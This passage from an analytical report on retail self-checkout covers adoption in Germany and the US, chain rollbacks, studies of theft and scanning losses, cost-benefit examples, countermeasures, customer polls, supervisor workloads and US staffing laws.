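| 2015 | 2,150 | |
| 2019 | 4,760 | 22% |
| 2021 | 7,240 | 23% |
| 2023 | 16,000 | 49% |
| 2025 | 38,650 | 55% |

Percentage growth falls every year on a logistic curve, but in Germany it rose, so something other than imitation must have changed. Frank Horst of the EHI thinks the cause was a shortage of staff. He told the German press agency dpa that there would be no such boom if shops could find enough employees. This explanation fits the threshold model. Horst also said that Lidl, Aldi Süd and the drugstore chain Rossmann, which had all held back, were now investing heavily. A few decisions by chains that large can make a national total jump.

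Euro Security's *Every 18th checkout is a self-service checkout* (2025) reports that the number of German stores with fixed self-checkout machines rose by 143% in two years, to 10,366 in August 2025. But cashiers still ran 17 of every 18 checkouts, because most shops have no machines and those that do have fewer than four on average.

Adoption also varied widely between kinds of shop. Just over 40% of German drugstores had self-checkout, as did 44% of the DIY stores that belong to leading groups. In food shops, even after Germany's boom, the machines made up only about a tenth of all checkouts. The share in American grocery chains was nearly 40% in 2022, according to the convenience-store association NACS, citing the market research company Catalina.

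### How much of the shopping goes through the machines?

In the Leicester study, commissioned by the industry group ECR Retail Loss, self-checkout handled 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales in stores that had the machines, according to Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, because customers with a lot to buy tend to go to a cashier. The average self-checkout purchase was therefore worth about 60% as much as the average purchase at a staffed till. The share of transactions is the better measure of how many customers have accepted the machines, while the share of sales is closer to the share of cashiers' work that the machines have taken over, since larger purchases take longer to scan.

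Baker (2024), who works for FMI, reports that the share of US grocery transactions at self-checkout nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021, to 30%, and held steady in 2022. By 2021, 96% of the retailers in FMI's survey offered self-checkout. The latest edition of the survey, which Markenson summarised in July 2026, puts the share of transactions at one-third. That share therefore rose by about 15 percentage points in three years, then by only about three in the next four.

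Other estimates are much higher. Knowledge at Wharton cites a study that put self-checkout at 55% of American grocery transactions in 2022. Differences in samples and definitions probably explain much of the gap. FMI's figures are more useful for judging the trend, because they come from the same survey each time.

The American share may be close to its ceiling with current machines, because nearly every chain already offers self-checkout and shoppers with full trolleys have good reason to prefer a cashier. But barcode scanners also seemed close to their ceiling in the early 1980s, until cheaper equipment arrived. Self-checkout could likewise spread further if a machine made it easy to scan a week's groceries.

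### Thirteen years, or one, or more than 33

The deployment lag could be measured from August 1992, when Schneider's machine went into a live shop, or from 2004, when the consultancy IHL reported that a machine cost $20,000 to $23,000 and often paid for itself within 12 to 15 months. Some machines may have been profitable before 2004, in which case the lags in the right-hand column are too short.

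| End of the lag | From first use in a live shop (1992) | From paying for itself (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of US food retailers have it in at least one store (about 2005) | 13 years | 1 year |
| 30% of US grocery transactions (2021) | 29 years | 17 years |
| Half of US grocery transactions (not reached by 2025) | over 33 years | over 21 years |

The date in the first row assumes that the share kept rising after May 2005 at the pace of the previous three years. The third row uses FMI's figures. Wharton cites a higher estimate, which would put Americans past the halfway point by 2022 and make the lags at most 30 and 18 years.

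The scanner took roughly 11 to 15 years from its first pilot to reach half of American supermarkets. Self-checkout took about 13 years to reach half of food retailers, which is easier than reaching half of all stores. Reaching half of all stores must have taken longer, unless the early adopters were big chains that installed the machines in almost every store, which neither Clemens nor Albertsons did.

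This slow pace is odd if IHL was right that a self-checkout machine recovered its cost in little more than a year. Basker estimates that an early scanner took more than eight years. If profit were all that mattered, self-checkout should have spread much faster. Either shops had strong reasons to hold back, or the investment was less good than it looked.

The second explanation is more convincing. IHL's payback calculation included better customer service, which is hard to price; the chance to give cashiers other work, which saves money only if there is other work worth doing; and a fall in employee theft. In 2005, Tom Murphy, a consultant who had helped Kroger install its first machines, did not think losses at self-checkout were a serious issue, but retailers later disagreed. The industry had made a similar mistake with the scanner, when it quoted savings that most stores had not achieved.

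### What the chains removed

A shop can cut back on self-checkout by removing the machines, having staff operate them, or limiting how many items customers may bring. News reports often treat all three as removals, although an item limit still allows small purchases, which are the machines' main use.

| Date | Retailer | Change | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Walmart | Full removal | One new store in Jane, Missouri |
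| August 2011 | Albertsons LLC | Full removal | About 100 stores |
| Late 2011 | Big Y | Full removal (announced in September) | 61 stores, with about three machines each |
| 2013 | Costco and Jewel-Osco | Removal | Number of stores unclear |
| November 2023 | Booths (UK) | Full removal (announced) | 26 of 28 stores |
| By 2024 | Five Below | Removal or reduction | Number of stores unclear |
| 2024 | Target | Limit of ten items | Most of nearly 2,000 stores |
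| First half of 2024 | Dollar General | Conversion to staffed lanes, item limits and some full removals | About 12,000 of more than 14,000 stores with machines |
| 2024 | Walmart | Return to staffed lanes | Stores including Shrewsbury, Missouri, and Cleveland |
| March 2026 | Walmart | Return to staffed lanes, with a few machines left for delivery drivers | One of five stores in Philadelphia |

The 2011 removals were smaller than they sounded. Albertsons LLC had 217 stores, but only about 100 offered self-checkout when it announced the removal, Supermarket News reported. Another company, Supervalu, owned 460 more Albertsons stores and kept its machines, according to Chain Store Age's *Supervalu-owned Albertsons not removing self-checkout lanes* (2011). Kiosk Marketplace dates an Albertsons removal to 2013, which may be a mistake or refer to those other stores.

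Big Y, a chain in Connecticut and Massachusetts, installed its self-service machines in 2003 to speed up checkout. In 2011 it told Supermarket News that customers usually took longer with them, because lines stalled while shoppers waited for help with barcodes, coupons and payments.

Booths, a grocer in northern England, removed self-checkout from all but two of its stores. It sells a lot of loose fruit and bakery goods, and customers had to find each item on a screen, sometimes without knowing which kind of apple they had picked. The same machines would have been easier to use in a shop that sold mostly packets and tins. Booths' managing director also called them slow, unreliable and impersonal, according to Mollman (2023), in *A grocery chain is removing self-checkout after realizing executives hate it*.

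Dollar General is the largest case and the hardest to count. In March 2024 the American discount chain had self-checkout in more than 14,000 stores. According to PYMNTS's *Dollar General Reduces Self-Checkout Options to Increase Engagement, Decrease Shrink*, it said it would convert some or all of the machines in 9,000 of them to "assisted checkout", for use only when lines were long. It would also remove all the machines from 300 stores with high losses and limit self-checkout to five items in the rest.

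By the end of May the number had grown to 12,000, because the chain had converted about 3,000 more stores, according to Fortune (2025). Chain Store Age's *Dollar General to offer self-checkout in ‘limited’ number of stores* describes the 12,000 as "converted" away from self-checkout, while Grocery Dive describes self-checkout there as "removed or limited". The second wording is safer, because the March plan let a store convert only some of its machines. The number of stores that lost self-checkout entirely was therefore between 300 and 12,000.

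In 2020 Dollar General was rolling out self-checkout machines that it had built itself, and in 2022 it was testing stores with no ordinary checkouts. It then switched most of its stores back to staffed checkouts in about six months. It could do this quickly because staff could operate the same terminals, so stores didn't need new equipment. That should also make the decision easy to reverse.

Target piloted its ten-item limit on self-checkout in 200 stores in the autumn of 2023 before extending it to most of the chain. During the pandemic, customers could use self-checkout for purchases of any size. The company said customers had a better experience when they could choose the kind of lane that suited them, but the limit removes that choice for customers with more than ten items.

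Walmart's self-checkout rollbacks in 2026 drew attention well beyond the stores affected. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Walmart’s rollback of self-checkout continues. This time in South Philadelphia* came out in late April, after the change there in March. The company said it was responding to customers, staff and local shopping patterns. Its four other stores in the city made no such change, and in 2024 a spokesperson said that almost all Walmart stores offered self-checkout.

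### Was it a retreat?

Dollar General cut back self-checkout in 12,000 stores, more than the number of stores in Germany that had it a year later. If each store had two machines, the change affected 24,000 machines, or about 12% of the number that makers shipped worldwide in 2024. If each had four, the share would be 23%.

In 2011, Albertsons LLC and Big Y together removed self-checkout machines from about 160 stores, far fewer than the 1,200 where Walmart installed them two years later.

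Chains that removed machines often brought them back. Walmart had pulled self-checkout from its store in Jane, and from some others by 2011, before it placed its huge order. Costco removed its machines in 2013 but was installing them in more stores by 2019. Kroger tested a store without self-checkout in 2011 and has since invested in AI to reduce losses at its machines. A removal may only mean that the machine didn't suit that store at the time.

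In the United States as a whole, the self-checkout market contracted in 2024 and recovered in 2025, when better systems for preventing losses encouraged grocers and big-box chains to invest again, according to Datos Insights. The firm sells research to the industry, and its press releases are consistently positive about self-checkout, but FMI's surveys point the same way. They measure self-checkout's share of transactions, which replacing old machines can't inflate. That share was slightly higher in the 2026 survey than in 2021, although a survey of food retailers may miss much of what happened at discount chains such as Dollar General and Five Below.

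The best evidence for a wider retreat comes from a more recent edition of an annual industry survey. Only about a third of the retailers surveyed planned to invest in self-checkout in 2026, far fewer than the year before, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026). This could be the start of a decline in purchases, and shipment figures for 2026 should help show whether it is. But a chain that stops buying machines may still keep the ones it has. Walmart already offers self-checkout in almost all of its stores, so it could stop adding machines without removing any.

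## How much did theft and scanning errors cost?

Retailers installed self-checkout for years without knowing how much stock they lost through it. *Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2018) quotes a manager who thought that having figures earlier might have led to "a very different approach to the roll out". (This is Adrian Beck of the University of Leicester, not the Beck of the European barcode study.) Most studies since then have found that the machines raise losses, but estimates range from less than 0.5% to more than 3% of the money that passes through them. A busy supermarket can easily afford self-checkout at the low end of that range, but hardly any shop can at the high end.

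### Counting what isn't there

A shop works out its shrink by subtraction. If it bought 1,000 tins of soup, sold 900 and finds 92 on the shelves, its shrink is eight tins. The count doesn't show whether a customer stole them, a cashier let a friend have them, or the supplier delivered too few. Many shops count their stock only once a year, so the tins may have gone missing 11 months earlier.

Some mistakes at self-checkout also distort the stock records without costing the shop anything at first. A customer buying one tin each of four flavours of cat food may scan the chicken one four times. The shop gets the right money, but its records now show too few tins of chicken and too many of the other three flavours. Other customers scan an item twice and pay twice, which hides some of the losses.

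Cameras can show that an item passed the scanner without registering, but not whether the customer intended it. In the 2026 Leicester study, led by the criminologist Matt Hopkins, retailers' estimates of the share of losses due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%, according to the University of Leicester. *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (Beck, 2022), which surveyed 93 retailers, found an average estimate of 43% for fixed machines. Only about a third of those retailers had done any research to check their figure. A retailer's view of the cause determines whether it buys gates to stop theft or redesigns its screens to reduce honest mistakes.

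### From "little effect" to a third more

The first of these studies, *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (Beck, 2011), used case studies of retailers and a survey of their employees, and concluded that the available data showed little effect on shrink. The machines may have caused little loss at the time, or the loss may have been too small to show up in the data. If a shop put a tenth of its sales through the machines and lost an extra 1% of those sales, its shrink would rise by 0.1% of total sales. Normal year-to-year variation could easily hide an increase of that size.

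Beck and Hopkins studied nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015. They found significantly higher losses with self-checkouts and mobile scanning, according to ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity*.

The 2018 study drew on 13 retailers with combined sales of €586 billion. Its unwelcome results are more credible because NCR, the largest maker of self-scanning systems, helped pay for it. Four of the retailers compared shrink in their stores with and without fixed machines.

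| Retailer | Shrink without machines (% of sales) | Shrink with machines (% of sales) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grocer | 0.39 | 0.52 | 33% |
| Second grocer | 0.67 | 1.27 | 90% |
| Third grocer, machines that check weight | 0.66 | 1.00 | 52% |
| Third grocer, machines that don't | 0.66 | 1.63 | 147% |
| Non-grocery retailer | about 0.75 | about 0.81 | 8% |

For the third grocer, Beck reports 0.62% for stores without machines, but both of his percentages imply 0.66%. The figures for the non-grocery retailer are calculated from the gap he reports. That retailer had at most four machines per store and watched them closely, which may be why its losses rose so little.

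Beck warned that he couldn't tell whether the stores were otherwise alike. The 147% is especially shaky, because it comes from just 32 stores.

Losses were also higher in stores that used the machines more. Beck indexed the losses of about 2,000 stores, with 100 for stores where just over 30% of transactions went through self-checkout and 121 for stores where the share was in the high 50s. He treated the 21-point difference as 21 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of sales and concluded that shrink would be 31% higher. On an ordinary index, a rise from 100 to 121 would mean it was 21% higher.

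The most direct evidence came from video. One retailer used software and human reviewers to spot items that crossed the scanner without registering, and another watched every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of the two retailers' combined €72 billion in self-checkout sales. Self-checkouts took 27% of all sales by value, so the loss was 0.12% of the stores' total sales, or less than a tenth of their shrink.

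From all this Beck derived a rule of thumb, still used in the trade, that fixed self-checkout machines add shrink equal to 1% of the sales that go through them. In Canadian Grocer's example, a store with a quarter of its sales at self-checkout would lose an extra 0.25% of total sales. Less than half of that 1% was measured on video. The rest is Beck's allowance for what the cameras missed, such as customers who weighed grapes as carrots or left without paying.

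Spot checks may understate losses from theft and scanning errors. Five retailers spot-checked the baskets of customers who used hand-held scanners and found errors in 2.88% of them. One grocer rescanned every item in nearly 20,000 baskets and found errors in 43.4%. Losses were 0.31% of hand-held sales in the spot checks and 4.68% in the full checks. Retailers might also find higher losses at fixed machines if they checked more carefully.

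By 2022, retailers in one survey blamed self-checkout for about 20% of their unexplained losses, or 23% among those that had researched it. That is roughly double the share in the video study, but it covers hand-held and phone scanning as well as fixed machines. The figures are opinions, mostly from people who work in loss prevention, and the survey received a grant from Everseen, which sells cameras that detect missed scans.

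### The 2026 study

The 33% gap in losses that Hopkins found between stores with and without machines may partly reflect where chains put them, although Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) describes the stores as comparable. The 22% rise in the first year avoids this problem by comparing stores with their own past, but a general increase in shoplifting could have inflated it. Both comparisons found higher losses with the machines, so the machines probably raise losses, though the size of the effect varied widely between retailers, formats and kinds of customer.

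If a grocer's shrink were 0.67% of sales, the average Beck used in 2018, a 22% rise in shrink would cost it 0.15% of sales. At the 1.5% he mentioned in 2022, the same rise would cost 0.33%.

The study also found that total losses were no higher than in 2018, according to Convenience Store, which took this as a sign that the industry was learning to manage the machines. But The Grocer reports that self-checkout losses had grown as a share of store sales. Both can be true only if other losses fell. Some thieves may have moved from the aisles to the checkout, and cashiers have fewer chances to undercharge their friends now that machines handle half of the transactions. If so, shops would have lost some of this stock even without self-checkout. The two studies also covered different retailers, so the comparison over time is rough.

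According to the newsletter writer Dremin, self-checkout losses rose from 0.12% to 0.28% of store sales, but only from 0.44% to 0.46% of sales through the machines. That would mean customers had become hardly any less accurate or honest, and losses grew because shops sent more sales through self-checkout. But the figures don't quite fit with Neerman's report that the machines take 41% of sales on average. At that share, a 0.46% loss would be only 0.19% of store sales, not 0.28%.

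### Many small mistakes and a few full trolleys

The university gives the frequency and cost of the main kinds of loss. The last column multiplies the two.

| What happens | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average cost | Cost per 1,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer misses a scan | 1% to 4.8% | €2.50 | €25 to €120 |
| The customer picks the wrong product on the screen | 0.18% to 0.2% | €1.50 | about €3 |
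| The customer leaves without paying for anything | much rarer | €88 | €88 for each case |

Choosing the wrong product, the trick with the grapes, costs shops very little. Leaving without paying, which the trade calls a *walkaway*, costs as much as 35 missed scans. If just one transaction in 1,000 ended in a walkaway, shops would lose about as much to walkaways as they do to missed scans.

They may already cost more than that. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout “Walkaway” Problem* reports a survey of 18 retailers from late 2025. The few that measured walkaways typically put them at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales, and some retailers thought they made up 20% to 30% of all self-checkout losses. Together, these figures imply total losses of at least 1% of self-checkout sales, nearer to Beck's rule than to the 0.46% in Dremin's newsletter. But the two ranges may come from different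 retailers, and several admitted they had no reliable data. Some walkaways are accidents, because a contactless payment can fail without the customer noticing, and this problem has grown as more people pay that way.

### Grabango's 3.5%

The highest estimate comes from Grabango, a company that sold checkout-free technology as a replacement for self-checkout. In November 2023 it announced that shops lost 3.5% of sales at self-checkout, more than 16 times the rate at cashier-run checkouts (Kiosk Marketplace, 2023). According to CSP Daily News' *Theft With Self-Checkout Amounts to 3.5% of Sales*, Grabango used computer vision to record what shoppers picked up in nearly 5,000 transactions and compared it with what they paid for. It found unpaid goods in 6.7% of self-checkout transactions and 0.32% of those with a cashier.

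The method is sound in principle, and it could catch items that never came near the scanner, which Beck's video study would have missed. But the sample is small. If half of the transactions went through cashiers, 0.32% of them is only eight, so the claim of "16 times" depends on very few baskets. The average loss is also suspiciously large. If 6.7% of transactions lost 3.5% of sales, the unpaid goods in each were worth about half of an average basket, whereas a missed scan in the Leicester study cost €2.50. Grabango may have picked stores with unusual problems, or its cameras may have made mistakes. The company also stood to gain if shops believed its figure, which is best read as the upper end of the range.

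### When do the machines pay?

A supermarket with sales of $500,000 a week might put 26% of them through self-checkout, close to the share in Beck's video study. By Beck's rule, self-checkout would add losses of 0.26% of total sales, or $1,300 a week. If a cashier costs $18 an hour, the machines would have to save about 72 hours of work a week just to cover those losses.

Suppose that a cashier rings up $800 in sales an hour. The $130,000 that goes through the machines would have needed about 162 cashier hours. But somebody has to watch the machines, which takes 98 hours a week if the store is open 14 hours a day. The net saving is about 64 hours, or $1,160, so the store is $140 a week worse off, even before it pays for the machines. The table changes one assumption at a time.

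| Change to the example | Labour saved per week | Extra stock lost per week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,160 | $1,300 | −$140 |
| A cashier costs $25 an hour | $1,610 | $1,300 | +$310 |
| A cashier costs $12 an hour | $770 | $1,300 | −$530 |
| The machines take 41% of sales | $2,850 | $2,050 | +$800 |
| The machines take 15% of sales | −$80 | $750 | −$830 |
| The machines lose 0.44% of what they take (Beck's video data) | $1,160 | $570 | +$590 |
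| The machines lose 3.29% more than cashiers (Grabango) | $1,160 | $4,280 | −$3,120 |

Heavier use raises losses but still makes the machines more profitable here, because the same employee can watch them whether they are busy or idle. An item limit that cut the machines' share of sales from 41% to 26% would reduce weekly stock losses by $750 but raise weekly labour costs by almost $1,700. The limit would make sense only if losses per dollar of sales were much higher for large baskets than for small ones. When hand-held shopping baskets were fully rescanned, 68% of the largest contained an error, against 26% of the smallest, but the largest also held several times as many items.

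The example may make the machines look less profitable than they are. It counts every lost item at full shelf price, but some thieves would never have bought the goods, and in those cases the store loses only what it paid for them. It also leaves out customers who come because the lines are shorter. Where a shop can't find cashiers, as in Germany, a saved hour of work is worth more than the wage because the lane would otherwise be closed.

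Self-checkout looks less profitable in small stores. If a discount store needs both of its two employees on duty to stock shelves and keep the shop open, self-checkout saves few wages, and the extra losses remain. That would help to explain why Dollar General cut back on self-checkout in thousands of small stores while big supermarkets kept buying the machines.

### What the countermeasures achieved

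Weight checks, the oldest defence, compare the weight of the goods in the bagging area with the weight of what the customer has scanned, and stop the machine if they differ. In the 2022 survey, 71% of grocers used them, and retailers rated them the most effective measure. But both retailers in Beck's video study had switched theirs off, mainly because they set off too many alerts. A false alarm delays an honest customer and takes an employee away from watching other customers.

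Newer systems use cameras to detect items that cross the scanner without registering. They can show a message asking the customer to check or rescan, instead of stopping the machine. According to the Leicester study, more than 80% of customers who see such a message correct the mistake, but that figure covers only the mistakes the system detected. In the same study, technology for detecting missed scans reduced losses by 9%. Either the cameras overlooked most missed scans, or much of the loss happened in other ways. Convenience Store reports that most of these systems can't catch walkaways, and that some retailers expect thieves to adapt by stacking products or making payments fail on purpose.

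Screens that show customers a live video of themselves reduced losses by 12%. In the example above, that would save $156 a week, enough to turn the store's loss of about $140 into a small gain, though the store would still have to buy the screens. The 9% reduction from missed-scan detection would save $117 and leave the store with a small loss.

Exit gates, which typically open only for customers who have paid, produced the most striking result. One retailer reported 28% fewer walkaways, and The Grocer adds that store losses fell by 0.3% to 0.4% of sales over 12 months. For a store with $500,000 in weekly sales, that is $1,500 to $2,000 a week, more than all of the extra loss in the example. The fall in walkaways can't explain the whole saving, since walkaways would have had to cost more than 1% of sales beforehand. The gates may also have stopped people who meant to push a full trolley out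 without going near a checkout, or something else may have changed at the store that year.

Staffing also affects losses. The retailers Beck interviewed in 2018 thought one employee could watch five or six machines. But adding staff reduces the saving from the machines. In the example, a second employee at the machines would cost another $1,764 a week, more than the value of all the stock they could save.

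### Did AI bring American buyers back?

AI detection was still mostly at the pilot stage in 2022, when 53% of grocers said they were testing or planning to use software to spot missed scans. By August 2026 the British supermarket chain Morrisons had signed a long-term agreement with Everseen to introduce its computer vision, according to Retail Customer Experience. Datos Insights credits such systems with the American market's recovery in 2025.

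The timing fits, but Datos Insights offers no figures that connect AI detection to the recovery. Shoplifting also fell in 2025, according to a National Retail Federation report described in SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study*, and that would have made the machines look like a better investment with or without AI. Some chains may just have had old machines to replace. A 9% cut in losses is a modest reason to return to a technology, unless the newest systems do much better. It could still have mattered to shops that were close to breaking even, which are the most likely to change their minds. AI detection therefore probably contributed to the recovery, but there isn't enough evidence to call it the main cause.

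### Stopped, slowed or redirected?

Losses didn't stop self-checkout from spreading. Makers shipped nearly three times as many machines in 2025 as in 2018, the year Beck told the industry that the losses were real. In Germany, the number of machines more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and shrink grew by 3.2% in 2025 while shop sales grew by 2%, according to EHI (2026). Food Trade News (2025) argues that self-checkout failed because shops deployed it on a scale that assumed perfect behaviour and a tolerance for loss that they no longer have, which describes some American chains well.

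Losses probably slowed the spread very little in the early years, because hardly anyone had measured them. A loss-prevention manager told Beck that the operations team could therefore dismiss any estimate. Not knowing the size of the losses may even have led retailers to expand faster, and some of the later removals look like a correction. Losses probably slowed buying in the United States in 2024, when Dollar General and others were cutting back, although the shipment figures can't separate theft from other causes.

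Theft and scanning errors most clearly affected where shops kept the machines and how they ran them. Dollar General removed the machines completely only from stores with high losses, and had employees operate them in most of the others. Other chains added gates, cameras and staff, which make each machine more expensive. The extra cost is easier to justify in large, busy supermarkets with high wages than in small shops that have few cashier hours to save.

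## Did customers and lawmakers turn against self-checkout?

Chains that cut back on self-checkout often said they were responding to customers as well as to theft. In polls, about as many Americans would choose a machine as a cashier when the lines are equal, but people with a lot to buy tend to want the cashier. The grocery workers' union has driven much of the legal backlash, which is newer. Three California cities now require one employee for every three machines, and Rhode Island's limits start in January 2027. None of these laws bans self-checkout, but most of the affected stores in Long Beach, the first city to act, shut down their machines.

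### What people say and what they choose

In June 2024 the polling company Redfield & Wilton Strategies surveyed 2,500 eligible American voters for Newsweek. According to Salon (2024), 43% supported removing self-checkout from shops, including 23% who strongly supported it. The most common complaint, at 62%, was that the machines take cashiers' jobs. Other reasons were wanting to speak to a person (40%) or pay in cash (27%). Support for removal is a poor guide to how much people use the machines, because someone who worries about cashiers' jobs may still use one to get home sooner.

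Some customers also resent doing unpaid work. Selyukh's *Some big retailers reverse course and scale back their use of self-checkout* quotes a Dollar General shopper who told NPR, "I don't work here." Another shopper in the report said she would miss the machines.

Other surveys asked people which kind of checkout they prefer. The American figures come from the pollsters AP-NORC (2020) and YouGov (2019, 2023). The British ones come from a poll for Belonging Forum (2025), which campaigns against social isolation, and a survey for The Grocer.

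| Survey | People asked | Situation | Prefer a machine | Prefer a cashier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2017 | US adults | Paying at supermarkets and convenience stores | about 25% | not given |
| YouGov, 2019 | 1,562 US adults | No other customers at the checkout | 36% | 58% |
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,780 US adults | Equal lines | 44% | 46% |
| Belonging Forum, 2024 | 10,000 UK adults | Main supermarket shop | 30% | 41% |
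| The Grocer, 2025 | Over 1,000 UK self-checkout users | Buying groceries | 54% | 30% |

The YouGov rows are correct only if its answers follow the order of the question. The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from a quarter to 44% is only rough evidence that Americans have come to like the machines more. For example, when lines are equally long, a shopper may prefer the machines because they expect that line to move faster, but this reason doesn't apply in an empty shop. The Grocer's figure is high partly because the survey left out everyone who avoids self-checkout.

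Shoppers are less likely to use self-checkout for larger purchases. In The Grocer's survey, 79% used it for a top-up shop, 58% for a medium-sized one and 32% for a large or weekly one. Customers also prefer the machines for embarrassing products, such as condoms and haemorrhoid cream, according to the University of Illinois' *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*.

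Self-checkout handled 54% of transactions in the Leicester study, but that figure may be no better than polls as a measure of what customers want, because some of them had little choice. When The Grocer asked what made people use self-checkout, 43% said the staffed checkouts were too busy and 31% said none were open. A shop can raise its self-checkout share by having fewer cashiers on duty, even if customers don't prefer the machines. In FMI's American survey the share is only about a third, so Americans don't seem to use the machines much more than they say they would like to.

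### When the cashier is gone

Santiago Gallino of the Wharton business school was giving an opinion when he warned about forced self-checkout. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that grocers find the effect on loyalty hard to measure, because customers who leave seldom explain why.

*Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* (Nusrat and Huang, 2024) compared customers' loyalty to a store after self-checkout and after a regular checkout, across five studies. Some participants imagined a shopping trip, then answered questions about how valued they felt and how likely they were to return. Loyalty was similar after both kinds of checkout when customers bought six items. It was significantly higher after a regular checkout when they bought 18, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

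Nusrat and Huang argue that self-checkout can reduce loyalty because customers feel entitled to service and find it rewarding to be spared the effort. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* reports that participants who saw the extra work as rewarding in itself were as loyal as customers with a cashier. A shop might therefore lose less loyalty if it rewards customers for doing that work.

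These results are weak evidence about lost sales. A statistically significant difference may still be small, and people who say they are less likely to return often do return if the shop is close to home. The studies also compared two kinds of checkout, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the choice between them. A shopper who chooses a machine when a cashier is free may feel quite differently from one who finds every staffed lane closed. The Belonging Forum poll has the same weakness. In that poll, 48% of British adults said they would be more likely to return to a shop where a person served them, and 9% said less likely.

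Several British supermarkets have acted as if customers care about being able to choose a staffed till. Nearly 250,000 people signed a 2022 petition against Tesco replacing cashiers with machines. In 2024 Asda said its self-checkout rollout had reached its limit and promised to staff its existing tills for longer. The head of Morrisons said the chain "went a bit too far" and that some stores were reducing their machines. Waitrose promised that customers could always ask for a staffed till. But Lidl was adding self-checkout to its standard stores at about the same time. In The Grocer's survey, 67% of self-checkout users thought their supermarket had the right number of machines, and the rest split almost evenly between too many and too few.

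### How many machines can one person watch?

Customers often take out their frustration on the employee who supervises the machines. ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) surveyed 6,170 of these employees at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Most usually worked alone. The table shows how many machines those lone supervisors watched and how many all respondents thought they could manage.

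| Machines | Lone supervisors who watch this many | Staff who think they could manage this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28% | 53% |
| 5 or 6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7 or 8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

Only 37% of staff said they could monitor all their machines, while 38% could do so only when the shop was quiet and 25% couldn't do it at all. Having fewer machines helped only somewhat. Of staff with one to four machines, 47% could monitor them all, compared with 26% of those with nine or more. A quiet shop with eight machines may be easier to run than a busy one with four, especially if the busy shop sells a lot of alcohol and the attendant has to check ages.

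Training made a similar difference. Of the staff who had trained for about an hour, 35% felt able to monitor all the customers, compared with 53% of those who had trained for a day or more. But retailers had cut training. In a 2011 survey by the same group, two-thirds of supervisors had received at least a day of training, but by 2022 most of those with any training had received half a day or less.

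About a third of staff reported violence or verbal abuse at least weekly, and those with more machines reported it more often. Nearly all (96%) thought extra staff would help, though employees have an interest in having more colleagues. The nine retailers volunteered to take part, and one supplied half of the responses, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

American research suggests the same. The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* used data from more than 14,000 workers at 135 of the largest American service firms. The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024) reports that self-checkout was associated with more understaffing, and understaffing with more disrespect and bullying from customers. These are correlations, and firms already short of staff may have been more eager to install the machines. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024),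 a study of cashiers, describes how they tried to keep the peace with customers by blaming the machine or making up for it with exaggerated friendliness.

### What the laws require

American unions and lawmakers have tried to limit self-checkout since at least 2019, when the Oregon branch of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, proposed a ballot measure to limit grocery stores to two machines each. The measure never reached the ballot. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) attributes much of the recent wave of efforts to the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery staff.

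| Place | Main requirements | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, California | One employee per three machines; 15 items | In force since September 2025 |
| Costa Mesa, California | Almost identical | In force since April 2026 |
| Santa Ana, California | Almost identical | In force since June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | One staffed checkout per three machines | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
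| New York City | One employee per three machines; 15 items | Pending in July 2026 |
| Anaheim, California | One employee per four machines; 15 items | Pending in July 2026 |
| San Francisco | One cashier per three machines | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Ohio | One employee per three machines; 15 items | Pending in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | One staffed checkout per two machines; at most eight machines | Died in 2026 |
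| New York State | 10% discount for customers who use self-checkout | Died in committee in 2026 |

The terms of the Anaheim proposal come from Kiosk Marketplace, and those of the San Francisco proposal come from *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts* (Hughes, 2026). The last three rows draw on *Lawmaker proposes self-checkout discount* (The Post-Journal, 2026). California also has a statewide bill, but its sponsor has stopped pursuing it.

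Only the New York State bill treats self-checkout mainly as unpaid work. Its sponsor, Nikki Lucas, argued that customers who do part of the cashier's job should share the savings. Early drafts of Rhode Island's bill included the same customer discount as New York's, but legislators replaced it with staffing rules.

The final Rhode Island law requires enough staffed lanes for customers who don't want to use self-checkout, whereas Long Beach's law requires enough employees to watch the machines. A Rhode Island grocer running six machines will also need two staffed lanes, and whoever monitors the machines can't have other duties at the time. The ratio doesn't apply between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. The state will warn a store for its first violation and can then fine it up to $500 a day.

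The law's sponsors mentioned frustrated customers, especially elderly ones, but one also called it "a jobs issue", according to the Rhode Island Legislature's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). The governor thanked the local UFCW branch for getting the bill passed. Legal Newsline reported that an opponent replied that customers should have the choice, citing a trade magazine's finding that 44% of American grocery shoppers prefer self-checkout.

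Council member Amanda Farías introduced New York City's bill, which covers pharmacies and food shops, in March 2026. She presented it as a way to reduce theft and protect jobs, according to RetailWire. The penalties start at $100 for each employee present and rise by $100 each day, up to $1,000 per employee per day, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 729* (2026). A shop with 20 people working would owe $2,000 for the first day and $20,000 a day from the tenth.

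### Long Beach's closed lanes

Long Beach's ordinance covers drugstores and large food shops. Besides the staffing ratio and item limit, it requires shops to open a staffed lane before any machines, and it bans self-checkout for goods that need an age check or have anti-theft devices attached. The local UFCW branch sponsored the ordinance. Its political director told LAist that one worker sometimes had to oversee five or six lanes, which led to theft and left frustrated customers without help.

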